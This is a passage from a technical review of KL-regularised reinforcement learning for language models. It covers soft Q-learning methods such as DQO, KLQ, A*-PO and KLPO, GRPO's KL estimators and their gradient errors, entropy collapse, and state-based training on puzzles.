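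A model "looks ahead" in this theorem's sense if it has the right probabilities for what follows in the training text, even if it doesn't compare alternative continuations before it writes. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues object that next-token generation forces a model to commit to one choice at each step and to use the same computation for easy and hard tokens. They propose a training method called latent lookahead to address this. Their objection is about the computation available for each token, so it is compatible with the theorem, which is about the optimum.

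### Learning the values by regression

Because the optimal policy and the soft values determine each other, a language model can represent $Q$ without a separate network. One adds a value network $V_\phi$ and sets

$$Q(s,a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V_\phi(s).$$

Training $Q$ by least squares then also trains the policy. Schulman and colleagues had used the same decomposition in 2017 to relate soft Q-learning to policy gradients. The decomposition is useful in practice for language models because setting the initial policy equal to the reference gives a sensible initial $Q$.

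*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a fixed set of responses. It puts the reference model in the reward instead of in $Q$, which is equivalent. Its method, DQO, reduces the squared gap between the value of a prefix and the rewards, KL penalties and values that follow it, much as path consistency learning does. Since the responses come from the original model, DQO weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the original, with the ratio capped at $e$.

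They sampled 20 responses to each training problem and labelled them right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the model always chooses the most probable next token. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model only on its correct responses. DRO is the version of DQO that treats a whole response as one action. Both models have about 7 billion parameters. MATH is a set of secondary-school competition problems.

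| Method | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.57 | 58.56 | 39.65 | 17.04 |
| Rejection sampling | 82.03 | 71.40 | 53.60 | 21.74 |
| DPO | 82.03 | 68.16 | 63.46 | 23.18 |
| DRO | 79.91 | 66.92 | 62.92 | 24.56 |
| DQO | 83.01 | 74.22 | 64.51 | 24.90 |

DQO came first in every column, but Ji and colleagues did not compare it with PPO or with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt instead of training a value network. The comparison with DRO comes closest to isolating the benefit of token-level values. DQO beat DRO by 7.3 points for Qwen on MATH but by only 0.3 for Gemma.

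Ji and colleagues also tested how far the method should rely on its own value estimates, using a parameter $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the training target uses the actual outcome of the response, and a lower $\lambda$ gives more weight to value estimates for later prefixes. Reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to $0.95$ lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K from 64.51 to 60.20 per cent.

The learned values can indicate where a solution goes wrong. In one response to a problem about baseball cards, the estimated value fell from $0.67$ to $0.10$ at the first false equation. It later rose to $0.47$, although the response ended in a wrong answer. Adding explicit scores for correct partial solutions raised Gemma's results by 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH.

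Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, use the same form of $Q$ with fresh responses from the current model. They prove that fully minimising their loss at each round is equivalent to PPO with its usual limit on update size replaced by a KL penalty for leaving the previous policy. If the target moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the old $Q$ to the new estimate of the return, the penalty's weight is $\tau(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Their experiments used $\alpha=1$, which makes the weight zero, and took limited gradient steps instead of minimising the loss fully.

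The algorithm, KLQ, earned about the same reward as PPO on summarisation and dialogue with 1-billion-parameter models, and used the same amount of compute. GPT-4o mini, as judge, chose KLQ's responses more often than PPO's at every penalty strength tested, but each comparison covered only 32 prompts and the confidence intervals were wide. An early test suggested that KLQ benefits from relying partly on its value estimates, in contrast to DQO's results. The two methods differ in their data and tasks, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast.

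A third method needs only the value of the prompt, which comes directly from the formula for $V$. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, draw eight responses to each prompt from the reference and estimate

$$\hat V(x)=\tau\log\Big(\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}e^{r(x,y_i)/\tau}\Big).$$

Brantley and colleagues then train the model on one fresh response per prompt, reducing the squared difference between $\tau\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and $r-\hat V$. If the estimate $\hat V$ is exact, the optimal policy makes this difference zero for every response, whichever policy generated it. They prove that their method, A*-PO, can learn a nearly optimal policy without special exploration, provided the reference policy has at least some fixed chance of solving each problem.

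They trained models on MATH with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model are below. REBEL is another regression method, and MATH500 is a 500-problem test set.

| Method | Training hours | KL from reference | MATH500 (%) | AMC 2023 competition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.53 | 0.133 | 74.4 | 55.47 |
| GRPO | 20.15 | 0.172 | 73.2 | 55.86 |
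| REBEL | 14.67 | 0.124 | 74.6 | 56.88 |
| A*-PO | 11.01 | 0.078 | 76.2 | 56.25 |

A*-PO saves a lot of time, but its accuracy differs little from that of the other methods. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 57.8 per cent on 500 problems and GRPO scored 58.0, a difference much smaller than the standard error of about 1.9 points on each score. GRPO used only two responses per prompt, an unusually small group. In a separate test on longer solutions, A*-PO averaged 21.57 per cent over four competitions, compared with 21.52 for PPO and 20.97 for GRPO.

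Brantley and colleagues also departed from the theory in their experiments by using $\tau=0.5$ to estimate the value and $\tau=0.001$ in the regression. For a problem that the reference model solves a quarter of the time, the soft value is $0.477$ at the first temperature and $0.999$ at the second. With $\hat V=0.477$, a perfect fit would require the log-ratio of every correct response to be $(1-0.477)/0.001=523$, which would make their total probability far greater than 1. The regression can't reach its target, so in practice the method behaves much like REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of $0.477$. Its speed shows that a baseline computed in advance works well, but the results provide little evidence about the benefit of exact soft values.

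### Steering a model without retraining it

Soft values can also guide a model while it generates text. The optimal policy only reweights the reference model's token probabilities, in proportion to $e^{V(s\oplus a)/\tau}$, so a developer can leave the language model unchanged, train a value function for prefixes, and reweight the probabilities during generation. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) both start from this formula. Evaluating every possible next token would take too much compute, so the 2026 method scores only the few most likely under the original model and does not boost valuable tokens outside that group.

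The formula requires soft values, and average rewards are not a perfect substitute. In the example with two-token responses, a decoder that used average rewards would give each possible first token equal probability. Its regularised value would be $1.217$, below the optimum of $1.240$.

A model trained with DPO needs no separate value function, because its log-probabilities already combine reward and value. Rafailov and colleagues show that searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy is equivalent to searching with the reward, the reference and the soft value. They tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. On 256 Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, keeping five partial texts improved the model's win rate by 10 to 15 per cent against summaries that people had preferred. The improvement was comparable to published gains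 from a trained value function. Keeping more than five produced much longer and worse summaries, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as over-optimisation of the learned reward.

The same theory explains proxy tuning, in which a developer fine-tunes a small model and uses it to steer a large one. At each step, the method multiplies the large model's token probabilities by the ratio of the small model's probabilities after and before fine-tuning, raised to some power. If the small model has reached its optimum, the ratio for each token is the exponential of that token's soft advantage divided by $\tau$. But this advantage is calculated as if the small model will write the rest of the text. A large model may be able to finish a solution that the small one would get wrong, and the ratio is then too low for the tokens that lead to it.

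## KL and entropy terms in training reasoning models and agents, 2024 to 2026

In RLHF, the KL penalty keeps a model's outputs close to the text on which its learned reward is reliable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a program that checks the answer, so this reason for the penalty is much weaker. As RLVR became the main way to train models to reason, some developers dropped the penalty. Others found that widely used software had been computing it incorrectly. Many also saw the entropy of their models' outputs fall early in training.

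### Where GRPO puts the penalty

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters. It avoids the need for PPO's value network, which is typically about as large as the language model, by sampling $G$ responses to the same question and comparing their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

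If one response in four is correct, it has an advantage of $1.73$ and the others have $-0.58$. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_i\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_t\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\tau\,\hat K_{i,t}\Big\}\Big].$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a set range. $\hat K_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference at that token. DeepSeekMath used $\tau=0.04$ and 64 responses per question.

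PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the loss, which keeps the advantage calculation simple. As with A3C's entropy bonus, the penalty's gradient then accounts for the divergence at each token but not for that token's effect on later divergence.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effective temperature. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the gradient points in the same direction as it would with raw rewards at temperature $\tau\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For $\tau=0.04$, the effective temperature is $0.02$ on a question the model gets right half the time and $0.004$ on one it gets right 99 per cent of the time. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and only the penalty affects the model.

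### Three estimates of one divergence

The exact KL divergence between two models is a sum over all possible responses, so training software estimates it from samples. Programmers commonly use three estimators, which Schulman described in a blog post. With $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

$$K_1=-\log u,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad K_3=u-1-\log u.$$

$K_1$ is correct on average but can be negative. $K_3$ adds $u-1$, which averages zero under $\pi$, so it is also correct on average. $K_2$ is slightly biased. If the model gives two answers probabilities of $0.8$ and $0.2$, and the reference gives each $0.5$, the true divergence is $0.193$.

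| Estimator | If the first answer is drawn | If the second is drawn | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| $K_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| $K_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

GRPO uses the $K_3$ estimator of the KL divergence. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual reasons: $K_3$ has lower variance than $K_1$ and is never negative, both of which help stabilise training.

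### A correct value with the wrong gradient

Training depends on the gradient of the penalty, however, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the error to the fact that changing the model's weights changes both the estimate for each sample and the probability of drawing that sample:

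$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat K]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\hat K]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat K\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Putting the estimate in the loss and differentiating it gives only the first term, while putting it in the reward gives only the second. In the example, the true gradient with respect to the log-odds of the first answer is $0.222$. Training descends this gradient, so a positive value pulls the model back towards the reference.

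| Estimator | Gradient when placed in the loss | Gradient when placed in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | 0 | 0.222 |
| $K_2$ | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| $K_3$ | 0.300 | −0.078 |

Using the KL estimator $K_1$ in the loss adds noise but no regularisation. Using $K_3$ in the loss, as GRPO does, gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. In this example, using $K_3$ in the reward pushes the model away from the reference policy.

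The reversed divergence has a different optimum. If we treat a whole response as one action, Tang and Munos show that the best policy is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\tau\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For rewards of 1 and 0 and a uniform reference, the better answer has probability $0.707$ at $\tau=1$, close to the softmax value of $0.731$. At $\tau=0.1$ the difference is much larger: the worse answer keeps a probability of $0.048$, about a thousand times its softmax probability. For text, not even this formula is exact, because adding up the token-level gradients does not give the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

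*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes multiplying each token's estimate by the ratio $\rho$. This ratio equals 1 when the current model generated the data, but its gradient supplies the missing term. In the example, this corrects $K_3$ in the loss from $0.300$ to $0.222$. It gives the right gradient for the divergence at each token but ignores effects on later tokens. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another correction, which has the value of $K_3$ but the gradient of $K_2$. That gradient is correct only for data from the current model.

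Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the KL estimators $K_1$ and $K_3$ in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with KL coefficients from $0.05$ to $1$. Training collapsed partially or completely at every coefficient with $K_3$ in the reward, and was often unstable with $K_1$ in the loss. It was stable with $K_1$ in the reward and with $K_3$ in the loss.

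Of the stable arrangements, $K_1$ in the reward gave better models than $K_3$ in the loss. At a coefficient of $0.05$, the relative improvement for Qwen averaged 6.21 per cent on mathematics and 19.06 per cent on university-level science questions, while for Llama it averaged 15.94 per cent on mathematics and 3.65 per cent on science. However, the same coefficient can mean different amounts of regularisation in the two arrangements. Since smaller coefficients generally did better, some of the gain may come from a weaker effective penalty.

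### Keeping or dropping the reference

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes the best-known case for removing the KL penalty. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. It also checks answers with a rule, which avoids over-optimising a learned reward. The system trained Qwen2.5-32B to score 50 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 30 per cent for the first GRPO run.

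The DAPO team attributes that 20-point gain to better handling of overlong responses, a wider clipping range, a different way of averaging the loss and removing questions on which every response scores the same. Their breakdown does not measure the effect of removing the KL penalty, so the gain is not evidence about the penalty.

Later recipes removed the KL penalty for different reasons. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) cites simplicity and memory, since training without the penalty doesn't require keeping a second model loaded. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to use tools, follows DAPO in removing it to encourage exploration. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), another method for mathematics with tools, also omits it. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) keeps a penalty against the frozen initial model.

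A third option is to move the reference. The DeepSeekMath team did this in its iterative version of GRPO, resetting the reference to the current model at the start of each round. The penalty then limits movement within a round, but the model can drift arbitrarily far over many rounds. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

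The case for a KL penalty is stronger when the data are out of date. In large training runs, some machines generate responses while others update the model, so the responses come from an older version. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game with data up to 20 updates old, training was unstable without a penalty. A coefficient of only $0.005$ stabilised it, with either $K_1$ in the reward or $K_3$ in the loss. No arrangement they tested has the correct gradient in this setting, so the result is evidence that the penalty stabilises training, but not that training reaches the tilted distribution.

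*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends putting the KL penalty in the reward until software libraries adopt the ratio correction. It also warns that the same GRPO recipe gives different results in three popular libraries because they average the loss differently, so reports that say only "GRPO with KL" leave out details that affect the result. The DAPO team complained that OpenAI's o1 announcement and DeepSeek's R1 report withheld key training details, so published recipes may not reflect what the leading laboratories do.

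### Why entropy falls

In their first runs with PPO and GRPO, the DAPO team saw entropy fall quickly, until some groups contained nearly identical responses. To see why, suppose there are two answers and the better one, with probability $p$, earns 1 more than the other. A small policy gradient step of size $\alpha$ changes the entropy by about

$$-\alpha\,[p(1-p)]^2\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Entropy rises while the better answer is the less likely one, and falls once it becomes the more likely one. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that, more generally, entropy falls when the actions with higher advantages are already the more probable ones. A pretrained model that is usually right will therefore tend to lose entropy under any policy gradient method. Reusing the same responses for several updates makes entropy fall faster.

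Clipping can add to the loss of entropy. With the usual $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with probability $0.01$ can rise only to $0.012$ before clipping stops the update, whereas a token with probability $0.9$ has an upper limit of $1.08$, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed $1$. DAPO raises the upper limit to $1.28$ times the old probability and leaves the lower limit at $0.8$ times, which kept entropy higher. In DAPO's breakdown, this change added 2 points on AIME.

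Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding can have the opposite effect. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format before computing $\rho$. The rounding errors roughly cancel in the logarithm, but exponentiating them makes the ratio too high on average. Updates then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which favours falling entropy. Fixing numerical problems was enough to achieve a state-of-the-art result on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, scoring 79 per cent on its normal test set and 71 per cent on the harder one.

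They also found that training runs that kept entropy higher throughout tended to reach higher test accuracy, while entropy at the end mattered less. This is a correlation, and some changes that preserve entropy may help for other reasons. Their two control methods adjust the advantages or the clipping limits to hold entropy near a target, much as soft actor-critic adjusts its temperature. Among methods trained on slightly outdated data, these two gave the best results, and the resulting models were easier to train on new tasks.

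A plain entropy bonus is harder to use with text because most tokens are wrong at any given position. Suppose a model that puts all its probability on one token at each step instead spreads 1 per cent of it evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. This adds $0.16$ nats of entropy per token, or 164 nats over 1,000 tokens, but the chance of a response without a stray token falls to about 1 in 23,000. Choosing evenly between two good methods at the start of a solution adds only $0.69$ nats in total. A bonus that counts all entropy equally therefore rewards noise far more than a useful choice of method. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also warns that high token entropy does not necessarily mean useful exploration, and treats much of the recent evidence on reasoning models as preliminary.

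### Entropy, accuracy and repeated attempts

In 2025 Cui and colleagues reported a trade-off between entropy and accuracy during RLVR. Tan and Hong offer an explanation based on the tilted distribution. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, tilting multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. It therefore changes the model's accuracy $p$ without changing the relative probabilities among correct answers or among wrong ones. If training follows this path, the shortfall from the regularised optimum is

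$$\tau\Big[p\log\frac{p}{p^*}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p^*}\Big],$$

where $p^*$ is the optimal accuracy. The entropy of the model's answers also depends only on $p$:

$$H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+p\,H_{\text{correct}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}.$$

$H_{\text{correct}}$ and $H_{\text{wrong}}$ are the entropies of the reference model's correct and wrong answers. If these are 2 and 6 nats, raising accuracy from 25 per cent to 100 per cent lowers the total entropy from $5.56$ to 2 nats, although the correct answers remain as varied as before. Entropy can therefore fall just because the model makes fewer mistakes.

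A better test of useful variety is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. DeepSeekMath found that reinforcement learning improved majority-vote accuracy but not pass@$k$. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find, and did not add new abilities.

Average accuracy can rise while pass@$k$ falls. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 5 per cent of the time. If training raises the first success rate to 100 per cent and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises from 27.5 to 50 per cent, but pass@100 falls from 99.7 to 50 per cent. Exact tilting could not cause this, because it raises the success rate on every problem that the model solves only some of the time. A decline in pass@$k$ must therefore come from training that departs from exact tilting,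 for example because it samples too few successes on hard problems or because learning one problem interferes with another.

The objective itself can still produce little variety. GX-Chen and colleagues titled their ICLR 2026 paper *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, and the formula for the tilted distribution shows how this can happen. A checker that only marks answers right or wrong gives all correct solutions the same reward, so if one is 100 times as likely as another under the reference model, it stays 100 times as likely at every temperature. To make them equally likely, the rarer one would need a reward higher by $\tau\log100$, or $0.18$ at $\tau=0.04$. If one solution's reward is clearly higher, a low temperature leaves the other almost no probability.

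*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes the reversed KL divergence and the related Jensen-Shannon divergence to preserve diversity. The formula for the reversed penalty shows that it retains more low-reward answers. But if the reference makes one of two equally good answers 100 times as likely as the other, this penalty also leaves that ratio unchanged. Making rare correct solutions more common requires a different reward or a reference that already gives them more probability.

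One claim is that on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own responses, causes less forgetting than supervised training because it stays closer in KL to the reference model it started from. For a single question, the mathematics supports the part about closeness. Among policies that always answer correctly, the closest to the reference is the reference restricted to its correct answers. If the reference is right a quarter of the time, the divergence is $\log4=1.39$ nats. Training the model to reproduce one written solution that the reference would produce once in a million attempts requires a divergence of $13.8$ nats.

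Staying close to the reference model on the training questions does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities, because changing shared weights can affect unrelated answers. Shah and colleagues list forgetting among the problems that a KL penalty should reduce, but their science results do not show that a stronger penalty protects other abilities, since increasing the coefficient lowered performance on science as well as mathematics.

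### Anchoring the penalty at the sampler

Agents that use tools make outdated data hard to avoid, since one episode can take minutes. Even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, responds by using the policy that generated the data, the sampler $\mu$, as the reference. For a single decision in which outcome $z$ is worth $f(z)$, the optimum is $\mu$ tilted by $e^{f/\tau}$, and taking logarithms gives

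$$\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{\mu(z)}=f(z)-c,\qquad c=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[e^{f/\tau}\big].$$

Zhang's method, KLPO, fits this equation by least squares. As in path consistency learning, the equation holds for every outcome, so the sampler's data need no importance weights and there is no ratio to clip. The constant $c$ is unknown, but the value that best fits the data for the current policy $\pi$ is

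$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

For rewards of 1 and 0, a uniform sampler and $\tau=1$, this equals $0.5+0.120=0.620$ at the optimum, which is the correct $c$.

For whole responses, computing this constant requires the average reward for the prompt, which one response cannot provide. KLPO therefore works token by token and takes $f$ to be the token's ordinary advantage under the sampler. Advantages average zero, so only the KL term remains, and the two models' next-token probabilities determine it. Zhang then proves that the final reward $R$ can replace the unknown advantage without biasing the gradient. The resulting update is

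$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_t\Big(R-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\Big(\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi(v\mid s_t)\big]\Big).$$

In the two-action example, this changes the log-odds of the better action in proportion to $1-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The update stops at $p=0.731$, the softmax probability. KLPO needs one response per prompt, no value network and no separate reference model. Calculating the last expectation exactly requires storing the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each token. Drawing a few extra tokens from the sampler takes less storage and still gives an unbiased gradient, as long as the draws are independent of the response.

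KLPO's token-level target differs from the tilted distribution over whole responses because it uses ordinary advantages instead of soft values. In the earlier example of two-token responses, both first tokens lead to an average reward of 1 under a uniform sampler. KLPO's target therefore keeps them equally likely, whereas the tilted distribution assigns probability $0.607$ to the first token $a$.

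For agents, this difference can be an advantage. Tilting the distribution over whole episodes also tilts the probabilities of tool results, which the agent cannot control. Ziebart's 2008 model overvalued gambles for the same reason. KLPO avoids this problem by averaging over tool results.

KLPO's reference moves with the sampler, so the penalty limits the size of each step, as in mirror descent, rather than keeping the model near its original version. Zhang supports the method with proofs and leaves large-scale tests to future work.

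### Replacing the history with a state

All these methods treat the whole text so far as the state. In chess, for example, two sequences of moves that lead to the same position are then different states, and the model has to learn the best next move separately for each. Yuan and Xie (2026) argue in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* that this is one reason reinforcement learning seldom takes language models beyond what they could already do.

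They build on a lower bound from *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* In the worst case, finding a near-optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective takes a number of samples of order

$$\min\Big\{\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\ e^{R_{\max}/\tau}\Big\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With a maximum reward of 1 and $\tau=0.04$, the second term is about 72 billion. For a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts, the first term is about a million, so learning still depends on how often the reference stumbles on a solution.

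Yuan and Xie tested three puzzles in which the board contains all the information needed for the next move: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) and Futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequalities). One version of the model received the starting board and the moves so far, a second received only the current board, and a third received every board and move so far. After brief supervised training, all three were trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle. At test time, a separately trained model predicted each new board. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts by Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, with pass@128 before and after this training in brackets.

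| Model sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and moves | 93.5 (98 → 97) | 2.3 (22 → 4) | 0.1 (5 → 7) |
| Current board | 97.1 (100 → 98) | 76.1 (28 → 81) | 75.0 (11 → 85) |
| All boards and moves | 91.1 (96 → 96) | 57.4 (61 → 67) | 44.4 (20 → 55) |

Most of the improvement on Sokoban and Futoshiki comes from showing the model the boards, and removing the history improves results further. On harder versions of these puzzles, the model given only the starting board and the moves solved none, while the model given the current board solved 31.6 per cent in Sokoban and 42.6 per cent in Futoshiki.

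Giving the models the current board did not always raise pass@128, which fell with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B from 99 to 94 on Sudoku and from 98 to 96 on Futoshiki. In another test, Yuan and Xie supplied the true advantage of each move, which removed the need to estimate which moves deserved credit. The current-board version still did better on all three puzzles, which suggests that it generalises better between positions.

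However, Yuan and Xie did not let the models reason in words before moving, because a model that reasons step by step often works out future boards for itself. The results therefore show the value of supplying the state to a model that cannot write it down, and may overstate the benefit for ordinary reasoning models.

Yuan and Xie suggest applying the idea to programming, where the state would be the current code and error messages, and to mathematics, where it would be the results proved so far. In those settings, someone must decide what the state should contain, and mistakes in updating it can accumulate. Their performance bound includes an error term of $2H^3\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the probability of predicting the next state wrongly. With 20 steps and one error in 1,000 predictions, that term is 16, compared with a highest possible total reward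 of 20 in their analysis.
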